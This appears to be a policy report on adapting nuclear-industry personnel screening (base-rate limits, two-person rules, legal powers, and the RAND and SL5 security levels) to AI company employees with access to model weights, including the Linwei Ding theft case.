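A company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious. It uses a screen that catches 80 percent of malicious people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The screen flags 4 of the 5 malicious people and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones:

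| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | About 250 | About 4,745 | 4,995 |
| Total | About 254 | About 4,746 | 5,000 |

A flagged employee has about a 1.6 percent chance of being malicious. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose 5 percent of its staff, nearly all of them innocent, and would still employ one malicious person.

Better accuracy would help, but for half of the flagged people to be malicious, the screen could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,250 harmless people. No psychological test or credit report is likely to come close to that.

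A second check is more practical. If the 254 flagged people went through another screen with the same error rates, it would flag about 3 of the 4 malicious ones and 12 or 13 of the harmless ones. Roughly one in five of the people flagged twice would be malicious, which is enough to justify a serious investigation. But the company would miss about two of the original five malicious people. These figures hold only if the two screens make unrelated mistakes. A divorce could cause an innocent engineer's debts, drinking and bad temper at work, and he would then fail several checks for one reason.

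A flag is therefore a better reason to ask someone questions than to refuse them. The company also needs controls that limit what any employee can do alone, because it cannot tell the malicious person who passed the screen from the 4,745 harmless people who passed it.

### Requiring two people for critical acts

A two-person rule requires a second authorized person to take part in every critical act, or to watch closely enough to notice something wrong and stop it. The rule works even if no one has identified the malicious person in advance.

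In the illustration, an employee chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. If the company picks two at random, the chance that both are malicious is about 1 in 1.25 million. The real advantage of using pairs would be smaller, because people don't always work with random partners. A malicious employee might recruit a friend, or wait for a shift with a colleague who never pays attention.

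Insiders sometimes work together. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, insider conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes. They also describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to cooperate to open the vault. By their account, thieves kidnapped both managers' families, forced the managers to help, and left with £26 million. Prosecutors charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. A background check would not have helped if both men were honest and acting to save their families.

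The two-person rule can also slow an emergency response, so it suits dangerous, infrequent acts that are rarely urgent. The valve at Doel existed so that workers could quickly drain the oil into a reservoir if there was a fire. Requiring two people to open it would have made sabotage harder, but could have delayed someone trying to stop a fire from spreading. An alarm that sounds whenever someone opens the valve might be a better compromise there.

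Other layers of protection can fail too. Bunn and Sagan cite tests of 120 types of security seal in which testers defeated every type, taking about five minutes on average. Guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts in a set of cases at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. Several kinds of protection make a plant safer mainly because an insider has to defeat all of them and may not know about one.

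### What defenders of screening reply

People who run screening programs can fairly object that few programs refuse anyone because of a single warning sign. The NRC tells its inspectors that access decisions are based on "the total accumulation of information" about a person. A reviewing official who sees a worrying test score also has the person's interview, references and work history. This is a good answer to the false-alarm problem if officials weigh all the evidence, but an official who fears blame for letting in a saboteur may still treat every flag as a reason to refuse.

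They can also argue that false alarms are worth it when the possible damage is very large. In the illustration, the company would dismiss about 62 harmless people for each malicious one. At a cost of $200,000 per wrongful dismissal, it would break even if each malicious person would otherwise cause about $12.5 million in damage. The loss at Doel was many times that. However, this calculation leaves out the harm to the people wrongly dismissed. It also assumes that the company has no cheaper protection, though an extra lock or a second person might prevent the same loss.

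The best argument for these programs may be that screening also finds common problems. If 5 percent of the 5,000 staff had a serious drinking problem, the same screen would correctly flag 200 people and wrongly flag about 238, so nearly half of the flags would be right. A drunk reactor operator can cause an accident without meaning to, so a program that is poor at finding saboteurs could still make a plant safer.

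Technical controls also depend on the people who watch the cameras and decide who gets the keys, and a company needs some reason to trust them. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article based partly on decades of Defense Department research, argues for studying human behavior instead of relying on technology alone.

The argument from deterrence is the hardest to assess. A thief who knows that a plant will take his fingerprints may never apply, so he won't appear in any count of denials. Because the same argument could be made for any check, even a useless one, it doesn't help a company decide which checks to keep. Licensees do have some relevant evidence, because they must record when applicants withdraw their consent and what reason they give. If withdrawals rose after a plant added a check, that would suggest the check had discouraged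 some applicants, although some of them might just have disliked the intrusion.

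## The legal powers behind the screening

A nuclear plant can read a pipefitter's FBI record because Congress passed a law allowing it. The plant requires her fingerprints and a psychological test because it could otherwise lose its license. No such law covers AI companies, and they don't need a comparable license. An AI company can still screen an engineer before giving her access to its model weights, but only as an ordinary employer, subject to the laws that protect job applicants.

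### Section 149 and the operating license

Congress added section 149 to the Atomic Energy Act in August 1986 as part of an antiterrorism law. The first version covered only companies that held or sought a license to operate a reactor. In 2005 Congress extended it to every company that the NRC licenses or certifies, to applicants, and to companies that have told the agency in writing that they intend to apply.

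The U.S. Code's *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks* requires the NRC to make companies fingerprint people before letting them into a reactor unescorted. The company pays for the check, and the Attorney General and the NRC may give the company the results "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A private employer generally can't get an FBI record search without a statute that authorizes one. Congress has passed similar laws for a few other industries, including the securities industry, whose firms must fingerprint many of their staff.

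Section 149 also protects workers. It limits the use of old arrests and dismissed charges, and gives workers the right to correct their records before a final decision. Because these protections are in the statute, the NRC can't remove them through deregulation like the changes it proposed in June. The NRC's own rule also requires plants to keep the FBI's records confidential and hold them for a year after the person's access ends, as FindLaw sets out.

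The statute covers only fingerprints and criminal records. The NRC requires the employment check, credit report, psychological test and behavioral observation under its general power over licensees. Nobody may operate a commercial reactor without a license, and the NRC can fine a licensee that neglects its screening, or suspend or revoke the license.

Because every nuclear operator must require the psychological test, a pipefitter can't avoid it by working for another operator, and no operator can attract staff by dropping it. If only one AI company adopted strict screening, it might lose engineers to rivals with less strict screening.

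AI developers do not need a federal license to train or release a model, so the government has no license to which it could attach a screening condition. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement for showing the government advanced models before release. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

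### The Energy Department as owner and customer

DOE's power over its workers comes mostly from ownership and contracts. The government owns the warheads, the weapons material and sites such as Pantex, which it pays contractors to run, so it can make the Human Reliability Program a condition of the work. A contractor that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract, and a technician who refuses the yearly interview can't assemble warheads.

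Like DOE, an AI company can control access to what it owns, in this case its model weights. It can lock them up, require two people for every transfer, and move an engineer to other work. But it can't call on federal investigators or the clearance system, as DOE can.

### NASA v. Nelson

In *NASA v. Nelson*, decided on 19 January 2011, the Supreme Court considered how far the government can go in checking the backgrounds of contractors' staff. The case came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. NASA owns the laboratory, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it and employs its scientists and engineers. For decades NASA had not required background checks of them, but after a 2004 presidential directive on identity cards, the government extended its standard check to contract employees with long-term access to federal buildings. Caltech announced that anyone who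 did not complete the check in time would lose access and therefore their job.

Twenty-eight employees in jobs the government classed as low-risk sued, objecting mainly to two parts of the check. A questionnaire asked about illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment or counseling for it. A second form asked references, former employers and landlords whether they had any reason to question the person's honesty or any adverse information about matters such as finances, alcohol and mental stability. The employees argued that these questions violated a constitutional right to keep personal information private. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that they would probably win and blocked the check.

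The Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0; Justice Elena Kagan did not take part. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion assumed, without deciding, that a constitutional right to informational privacy exists. It held that the check would not violate such a right because the questions were reasonable for an employer to ask and the Privacy Act restricts what the government can do with the answers. The government did not have to prove that each question was necessary. The Court also refused to give contract employees more protection than civil servants who do similar work.

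The decision is more helpful to an agency that wants to check contractors' staff at its own sites than to one that wants to check people at a private company's data center, because the Court relied on the government's interests as an employer and proprietor. The Court has generally allowed the government more freedom in those roles than when it regulates the public. It did not decide whether the right exists or how NASA could use the answers to reject someone. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have held that the right does not exist.

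The case says little about an AI company that acts on its own. The federal Constitution restrains the government, while statutes restrain private employers.

### What federal law allows a private employer

If an AI company hires an outside firm to investigate an engineer who will be able to copy its model weights, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies. The company must notify her in a separate document and get her written permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. Only federal agencies can use the Act's national security exception to delay that disclosure.

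These rules don't seriously hinder the kind of check a nuclear plant does, since plant workers also sign a consent form and can correct mistakes. The Act is also more flexible for current employees. If the company suspects an employee of misconduct, it can hire outside investigators without warning her first. It must give her a summary of the findings only if it then acts against her, and it can leave out the sources.

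Psychological screening is harder to copy. The Americans with Disabilities Act, or ADA, has different rules for three stages of employment:

- Before a job offer, the company may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination.
- After an offer but before work begins, it may require one if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it.
- Once someone is working, an examination must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

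Courts can treat a personality test as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the MMPI, which nuclear plants have used, was a medical examination because it can reveal mental illness. Rent-A-Center had used the test to help decide whom to promote.

The company could therefore consider the MMPI for new hires. Giving an HRP-style psychological interview every year to engineers who show no sign of trouble would be much riskier. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA at most private companies, accepts some periodic examinations for jobs that affect public safety, such as policing and firefighting. It is unclear whether guarding model weights counts as such a job.

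Drug tests are easier to require because the ADA does not treat a test for illegal drugs as a medical examination, although the EEOC does consider an alcohol test to be one. Congress wrote an exception into the ADA that lets nuclear employers enforce the NRC's drug and alcohol standards, but AI companies have no equivalent.

The company also can't simply restrict the job to American citizens. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer with at least four employees generally may not discriminate by citizenship status when it hires or fires. The ban protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It does not protect people on temporary work visas, though a policy aimed at people from one country could still violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans national-origin discrimination. Section 1324b allows a citizenship requirement if a law, regulation, executive order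 or government contract requires it.

Export controls don't usually meet that condition. The rules behind the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic exclude the same protected groups from their definition of a foreign person. A company that cites export law as its reason for rejecting a green card holder has probably misunderstood the law.

A company that wants to look for foreign influence is safer asking everyone the same questions about foreign income, travel and obligations to foreign governments. Asking everyone would also catch Americans with secret foreign debts. Export rules for defense goods offer a precedent. According to Just Security, they direct companies to consider an employee's "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties, and do not treat nationality alone as disqualifying.

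### California's stricter rules

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, where state law protects employees more than federal law does. The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) covers outside reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written authorization and give the person a copy of the report on request, even if she gets the job. A violation can cost the employer $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater.

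Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that this effectively prevents counterintelligence checks. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, an organization that helps companies resist economic espionage. He objects to requiring an employer to show a job candidate an assessment of whether a foreign government might be using her. He asked Congress to override the state law so that technology companies could check their employees for foreign ownership, control or influence.

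He has a point about a few cases. If investigators find that the engineer draws a second salary from a foreign military program, she would learn from a copy of the report how much the investigators know, and so might the people paying her. But ICRAA restricts secret checks, and nuclear plants do nearly all their screening openly. ICRAA also has an exception for reports that an employer orders because it suspects misconduct.

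Overriding ICRAA would not be enough to keep these reports secret either. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would still require the company to give the engineer a copy of a report before rejecting her because of it, so Congress would have to change federal law too. If the company used its own investigators instead, it would avoid most of ICRAA but would still have to share the public records they found. California's general privacy law also lets employees of larger companies ask what personal information the company holds.

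Other California statutes restrict particular checks. Under the Fair Chance Act, an employer with five or more employees can't ask about criminal convictions until it has made a conditional offer. It must then weigh how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and give the applicant at least five business days to respond before making a final decision. With few exceptions, the employer can't consider an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction. A nuclear plant can weigh such an arrest with other evidence. ICRAA also generally keeps convictions more than seven years old out of background check reports.

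California bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs, but it makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. Model weights that a company keeps confidential should qualify as trade secrets, which would let the company run credit checks on staff who have access to them.

Since January 2024, California has generally barred employers from penalizing people for using cannabis away from work, or for a test that finds only the inactive traces it leaves in the body. Those traces can remain for weeks, so a standard urine test is a poor measure of whether someone is impaired. Employers can still use tests that detect the active ingredient, including some saliva tests, and can forbid employees to be high at work.

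Random drug testing of software engineers would be especially risky in California, where the state constitution's right to privacy binds private companies as well as the government. In *Luck v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co.* (1990), a state appeals court upheld an award of about $485,000 to a computer programmer whom a railroad had fired for refusing a surprise urine test. The court did not accept that her job affected safety enough to justify the test. Later courts have weighed privacy against employers' interests more flexibly, and a company could argue that a programmer who can disable an AI model's safeguards does affect safety. San Francisco also has an ordinance against random testing by employers.

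Many of these limits do not apply when the government requires the screening. The Fair Chance Act does not apply to a job for which federal, state or local law requires a criminal check. ICRAA's seven-year limit does not apply when a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to look for older records. The cannabis law exempts jobs that need a federal background investigation or clearance, and it does not override federal testing requirements. Diablo Canyon, the last operating nuclear plant in California, can therefore run the NRC's program in the same state as the AI companies. A company can't qualify for these exceptions by adopting a strict policy of its own.

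### The FBI check for dangerous pathogens

Congress has already required federal background checks for some private employees who need no security clearance. Laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, must register with the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture. Under a 2002 law, each person with access to these materials must pass an FBI security risk assessment.

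A researcher at a university or company sends the FBI a form and her fingerprints. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases, and reports to the department that oversees the laboratory. The department then tells the laboratory whether she may have access. Her employer learns the decision but does not get her FBI file. An approval lasts up to three years.

Some findings exclude a person automatically, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a commitment to a mental institution and a dishonorable discharge from the military. Foreigners other than permanent residents are excluded if they are nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Most other foreign researchers can pass. The department can also refuse someone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably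 suspects of being an agent of a foreign power.

A person who fails can appeal to the department, which may consider evidence without showing it to her. This protects intelligence sources but makes mistakes hard to contest. The automatic exclusions also leave no room for judgment. Someone with a felony conviction from 30 years ago would fail, while a nuclear plant's reviewing official could decide that the conviction no longer mattered.

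The check finds only what is already in a database. Bruce Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after the checks began, so he presumably passed. The government has since required laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability themselves and to keep monitoring them after they get access. An AI program could divide the work in the same way, with the government searching its own records and the employer judging conduct. The NRC already accepts a favorable pathogen assessment from the past five years in place of its own fingerprint check for access to radioactive sources.

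### Three ways to supply the missing powers

Congress could pass a version of section 149 for AI companies. The law would have to specify which companies it covers, perhaps by their computing power or research spending, and which jobs, such as those with access to raw weights. It would also need an agency to act as an intermediary between the companies and the FBI, as the NRC does. If the law required fingerprint checks, the main exceptions in California's criminal-history law would apply. It would not help companies require psychological tests or random drug tests unless Congress covered those too.

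The government could instead put screening into its contracts, as DOE does. *NASA v. Nelson* makes a constitutional challenge harder when the work is the government's own. A contract can also satisfy the exception in section 1324b if it requires citizens for a particular job. But a contract can't by itself entitle a company to read FBI records, and it binds only companies that want the government's business. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies in May 2026 to use their AI on classified networks, and that Anthropic was not among them. A screening requirement in those agreements would therefore not have covered Anthropic, one of the leading developers.

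Government officials could also check employees at companies that volunteer. Just Security suggests that the vetting help offered in the White House's June memorandum could work this way, with agencies keeping the sensitive information and giving companies only a recommendation on access. That would address Lyons's concern about showing people their own assessments, and keep companies from seeing criminal and intelligence files.

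However, a company that follows the recommendation is still the employer. If an agency advises against giving the engineer access and she sues, claiming that the real reason was her Iranian birth, the company would have to defend a decision without knowing the basis for it. Title VII has an exception for national security requirements, but only for those imposed under a statute or executive order, and a recommendation that a company may ignore probably doesn't qualify. The engineer would be in a worse position still, because she wouldn't have been told of any allegation she could rebut.

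| | Statute like section 149 | Contract terms | Voluntary federal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All that Congress names | Those that sell to the government | Those that volunteer |
| FBI records | Company can receive them | Agency can use them only where other law allows | Government keeps them |
| California's exceptions | Apply to the checks it requires | Some apply, depending on the contract | Mostly don't apply |
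| Worker's right to respond | Congress can guarantee it | Depends on the contract | Weak unless the government gives reasons |

The statute is the best of these options for screening every leading developer to one standard. It could still use the pathogen program's method, under which a company receives only the decision, not the file behind it. Voluntary checks are quicker to start and would suit a trial, provided that the government gave people at least a summary of the concern and someone to appeal to. Just Security would add a narrow override of state procedures for defined sensitive AI jobs, leaving other state protections in place. That seems more proportionate than removing the protections for a whole industry.

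### What Congress has done and proposed

Section 1513 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 is the existing law closest to the contract route. It took effect on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), and directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its procurement rules, which contractors must follow, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. The framework must cover workforce risks as well as tampering and data theft, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* The Pentagon could use it to require personnel screening, but the law does not itself give companies access to FBI records.

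A newer bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601), concentrates on insiders. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

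These companies would have to report how they vet personnel and control access to model weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of weights. According to Vincent, they would also have to report who has access to the weights.

The bill would therefore let the Pentagon see which companies screen carefully, but it wouldn't require any company to screen or give companies new legal powers to do so. Its guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary. A company with weak vetting might improve it before describing it to a customer worth $100 million, but the company would still have to work within California law.

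Banks also wrote to the Pentagon and the White House budget office in October, asking them to find out what the companies' existing programs miss. He acknowledged that the leading companies have internal security programs but argued that they could not handle the threat alone, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited the January conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets. Ding took more than 2,000 pages, including chip designs, and then advertised the technology to investors in China, according to Lyons. In an interview for Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described a similar reporting duty in the annual defense bill.

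Other proposals would provide guidance or government review:

- Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the National Security Agency (NSA) publish guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*.
- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.
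- A House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, Mondaq reports. ICRAA and the Fair Chance Act are general employment laws, so a ban of that kind would probably leave them alone.

The Gottheimer and Lawler bill comes closest to a license. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. As described, the review would cover what a model can do, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, but not who can copy it. Congress could add a personnel standard to such a review, but a model's weights can be stolen months before the model is ready for release, so the screening would have to start before the review.

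## How the parts would work at an AI company

The NRC built its screening program mainly to stop sabotage by terrorists and other non-state attackers. AI companies have to worry about sabotage too, such as an employee switching off a model's safeguards. But they also fear that a foreign intelligence service will steal their model weights, and some of the nuclear checks do little to prevent that.

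### Sabotage and theft

An AI company may not find out for months that an employee has copied a file, because the original is still there. People usually notice sabotage quickly. At Doel, the turbine lost its oil in 37 minutes and the reactor shut down. The company also can't undo the loss. A plant can repair a turbine, and police sometimes recover stolen uranium, but a thief who has the model weights can make another copy before anyone starts looking for the first.

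The thief may also have a government's help. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. An intelligence service with those resources could prepare an applicant with a clean record and good references. It could also offer to pay off an honest engineer's gambling debts after he has passed every check.

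Besides model weights, AI companies have techniques and design knowledge worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines those that make models better or cheaper to train. Such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An engineer can explain one in conversation and still knows it after she resigns, whereas a pipefitter who leaves a nuclear plant loses access to the equipment when the licensee cancels her badge. Neither nuclear program keeps screening people after they leave, but the experts RAND consulted thought that even amateur attackers could exploit an AI company's former employees.

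### RAND's security levels

In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* advised companies to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and to set up insider threat programs. It also defined five security levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend to algorithmic insights. A company at level 1 could probably withstand amateurs, while one at level 5 might withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable governments.

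The main personnel measures for protecting insights start at level 2, with security training, exit procedures for departing staff and protection for whistleblowers. At level 3, the company screens new hires for sensitive jobs, spot-checks how people handle sensitive material, and uses software to flag unusual activity on their accounts.

At level 4, employees with the most sensitive knowledge must disclose relationships that someone could use to coerce them, and travel abroad needs approval. People in powerful roles must take vacations, so that a colleague covering for them might notice something wrong. At level 5, only people with a security clearance or an equivalent can see certain insights, and nobody may work on them remotely. Some staff might also have to live on site, which the HRP doesn't require even of people who assemble warheads.

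RAND doesn't tell companies which level to choose. The experts it consulted agreed that insiders and human spies were among the main dangers, but disagreed about how much lost productivity the strictest measures were worth. The answer depends as much on the value of a company's secrets as on security, so a company could reasonably want level 4 for its weights and level 2 for most of its research.

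### The SL5 Task Force's levels for jobs

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force has a working group on personnel security, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from its host, the Institute for Security and Technology.

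Where RAND's levels rate a whole company's defenses, the task force's five sensitivity levels rate individual jobs. They run from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custodians of the weights at level 5:

| Sensitivity level | Background check | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
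| 4 | Disclosure form and interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; two-person approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Disclosure form and interviews with the employee and references | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Only people at level 5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. The draft calls this status a "clearance", but the company would grant it, and it wouldn't let anyone see classified information.

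Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need the government's help to withstand the attackers the standard is designed to address. They also don't resolve how to screen non-citizens and staff at foreign offices to an equivalent level, or whether states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring.

Government help might include warnings as well as vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that the AI Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, could give companies intelligence about insider threats. It also recommends that companies hire security officers who know how clearance decisions work.

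### What developers do now

Outsiders know little about how the leading developers vet their staff. Even Senator Banks had to ask federal agencies what the companies' programs miss.

The companies have said more about technical controls. In May 2025, Anthropic said it required two people to authorize access to its model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Those controls would hinder a thief, but they don't show how Anthropic chooses the people who authorize access.

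Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a senior leader of OpenAI's security team are listed as contributors to the SL5 standard. The list includes a disclaimer that contributing doesn't imply endorsement, so their inclusion shows that both companies know about graduated vetting, but not that either uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, but this is a guess that isn't based on an audit.

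A developer could publish more about its screening at little risk, including which kinds of job it screens, how often, and how many people it has refused or removed. Nuclear plants still use the NRC's checks even though would-be saboteurs can read about them in public regulations.

### Who decides, and who checks the decision

An AI company can easily copy the NRC's basic arrangement, in which the employer decides who gets access. The company needs written criteria and a reviewing official who doesn't report to the manager waiting for the new hire to start.

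The outside check is harder to copy. NRC inspectors can read a plant's screening files, and the agency can suspend the plant's license. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

The closest substitute for an NRC inspection is probably an outside auditor who reports to the company's board rather than its security chief. The auditor should be able to read any screening file, as a nuclear plant's auditors can, and to test the system with invented applicants. An auditor is still a weaker check than the NRC, because the company can replace one who finds too many problems.

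### Remote access and short lists

The NRC's screening rules cover people with remote electronic access, and an AI company could adopt this part almost unchanged, because an engineer who can copy model weights from home is in much the same position as a plant's remote administrator. But the company should not adopt the NRC's lighter criminal record check for people who work only remotely, because some of them will have the most sensitive access.

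An AI company could also keep a list of the people allowed into each vital area, but it would need a shorter time limit than a nuclear plant, where a manager must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. If a model has a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, its file is two terabytes, and an engineer with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. For the most powerful accounts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that the company grant access for a stated task and end it after a set period. This applies the NRC's principle over hours instead of a month.

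The company can also slow the copying by physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as the SL5 draft proposes. At one megabit per second, copying the same file would take about six months, which gives the company a good chance of noticing even if the screening has failed completely.

### Foreign influence

An AI company has to build its own check for foreign influence, because the NRC's rule has none and the HRP relies mainly on the clearance investigation for this.

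The SL5 draft starts with what it calls a "Private SF-86", named after the form people fill in for a security clearance. Employees would disclose their backgrounds, and the company would check what it lawfully could. It would have no access to intelligence files, but it could search business registers, published papers and conference programs, and might find a directorship that an employee had left off the form. The false answer would itself be a reason for removal, as it is at a nuclear plant.

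A good liar with no public record would still pass. This is the check for which government help would add most.

### Psychological and drug tests

Psychological tests are poorly suited to an AI company. The tests that nuclear plants have used screen mainly for mental illness, and an intelligence service is unlikely to choose an unstable person for a long assignment. Disability law also makes it risky to retest current employees or interview them every year. A company might identify and help troubled employees this way, but it could do so more cheaply by offering confidential counseling.

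Random drug tests make sense for a reactor operator, because an operator who is high could cause an accident within minutes. An engineer at an AI company who is high is more likely to introduce a software bug, which a second reviewer can catch. A secret drug habit also exposes an employee to blackmail, but the company can reduce that risk by promising not to fire employees who come forward. Within the limits of state law, it could still test employees who seem impaired while handling model weights.

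Brass-Gershovich and colleagues seem to have reached a similar view. The personnel measures they add include travel limits and living on site, but no drug or psychological testing at any level.

### Colleague reports and yearly renewal

Colleague reporting would work well at an AI company if the training changed. Sharif Mobley's coworkers had learned to look for shaky hands and bad tempers. AI staff need to recognize other warning signs, such as a colleague who asks for files from someone else's project, lends out a badge or has an undisclosed second job. These signs have an obvious connection to security, and the Defense Department study of cleared employees found that people were more willing to report conduct of that kind.

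Employees should also report when outsiders approach them for information. A supposed consulting firm might offer a researcher $2,000 for an hour's conversation about training methods, and she may not realize until the second call that it wants confidential information. She is more likely to tell the company if it treats such reports as routine.

The HRP's yearly recertification needs trimming for use at an AI company. The company could keep the supervisor's review, the updated disclosures and the new decision about whether the person should have access, but drop the physical examination and the interview with a psychologist. The SL5 draft's 13-month interval for weight custodians is already close to the HRP's 12 months.

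### A shared record of denials

If one company catches a spy, she can apply to its competitors the next week. Nuclear plants deal with this by sharing every denial, and AI companies have the same reason to do so. Mistakes in the shared records are a problem for both, but a worse one at AI companies, because so few of them build the most advanced models that a wrong entry could shut a researcher out of her field.

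A shared record for AI companies should therefore hold much less than the nuclear one. It could be limited to people found, after a chance to appeal, to have taken files or lied about their identity, and entries could expire after five years. It should leave out bad debts, unfinished inquiries and withdrawn applications. Even then, no regulator would make the companies keep it accurate, so they should adopt it only after the other nuclear elements that could work.

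### Three employees

Suppose a company employs a researcher who only queries unreleased models, an engineer who can move the weights between data centers, and an administrator who grants access to both systems. The table lists a set of screening measures for each of them, based on the nuclear rules. Section numbers beginning with 73 refer to NRC rules, and those beginning with 712 refer to DOE rules.

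| Check | Researcher | Engineer | Administrator | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, jobs, credit, references and criminal record | Yes | Yes | Yes | 73.56(d) |
| Repeat credit and criminal checks | Within 5 years | Within 3 years | Within 3 years | 73.56(i) |
| Foreign ties | Basic questions | Full disclosure, updated yearly | Full disclosure, updated yearly | Adapted from 712.11 |
| Review of need for access | Yearly | At least every 31 days, and after each task | At least every 31 days, by someone else | 73.120 for the researcher; 73.56(j) for the others |
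| Duty to report colleagues | Yes | Yes, with training and an exam | Yes, with training and an exam | 73.120 for the researcher; 73.56(f) for the others |
| Supervisor's yearly review against a list of warning signs | No | Yes | Yes | 712.13 |
| No pay cut merely because of temporary removal | Yes | Yes | Yes | 712.19 |
| Internal review of a denial | Yes | Yes | Yes | 73.56(l) |

The researcher gets the lightest package because she can't take the model with her. She could still ask it for help with a cyberattack, or get it to reveal something about how the company trained it. Just Security points out that the usual logs of who opened which file would miss this, because the model produces the sensitive material on request. It recommends logging what people ask and what the model answers, and no nuclear rule covers anything similar.

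The engineer's job is the closest to those the NRC lists as critical, which include jobs with administrative control over a plant's important digital systems. A strict copy of the rule would also require him to take a psychological test and a clinical interview, which the package omits. The company should instead put that effort into requiring two people for every transfer. If he needs to move a model, a second engineer approves the transfer, and the first engineer's access ends when it finishes.

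The administrator may never touch the weights, but she could create an account that lets someone else do so. For this reason, the NRC treats people who control access as critical, and section 73.56(k) requires a plant to screen the people who do its screening. Someone outside the administrator's team should approve any change to her own access and regularly compare the accounts she has created with managers' requests. A compulsory vacation, which RAND suggests for powerful roles, would let a substitute check whether the accounts and requests match.

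The full package costs the most per person, so the company has a reason to keep the second and third groups small. Under section 712.10, DOE makes managers look for other controls before they add a job to the HRP, and the same rule would work well at an AI company. If 400 people can move the weights, the company should ask why so many have that access before it screens them all.

### Linwei Ding at Google

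The best-documented case of AI theft by an insider is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Around June 2022, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023, he founded his own company in China and sought money from a Chinese government talent program.

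Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding told Google about neither company. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was promoting his company in China, an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

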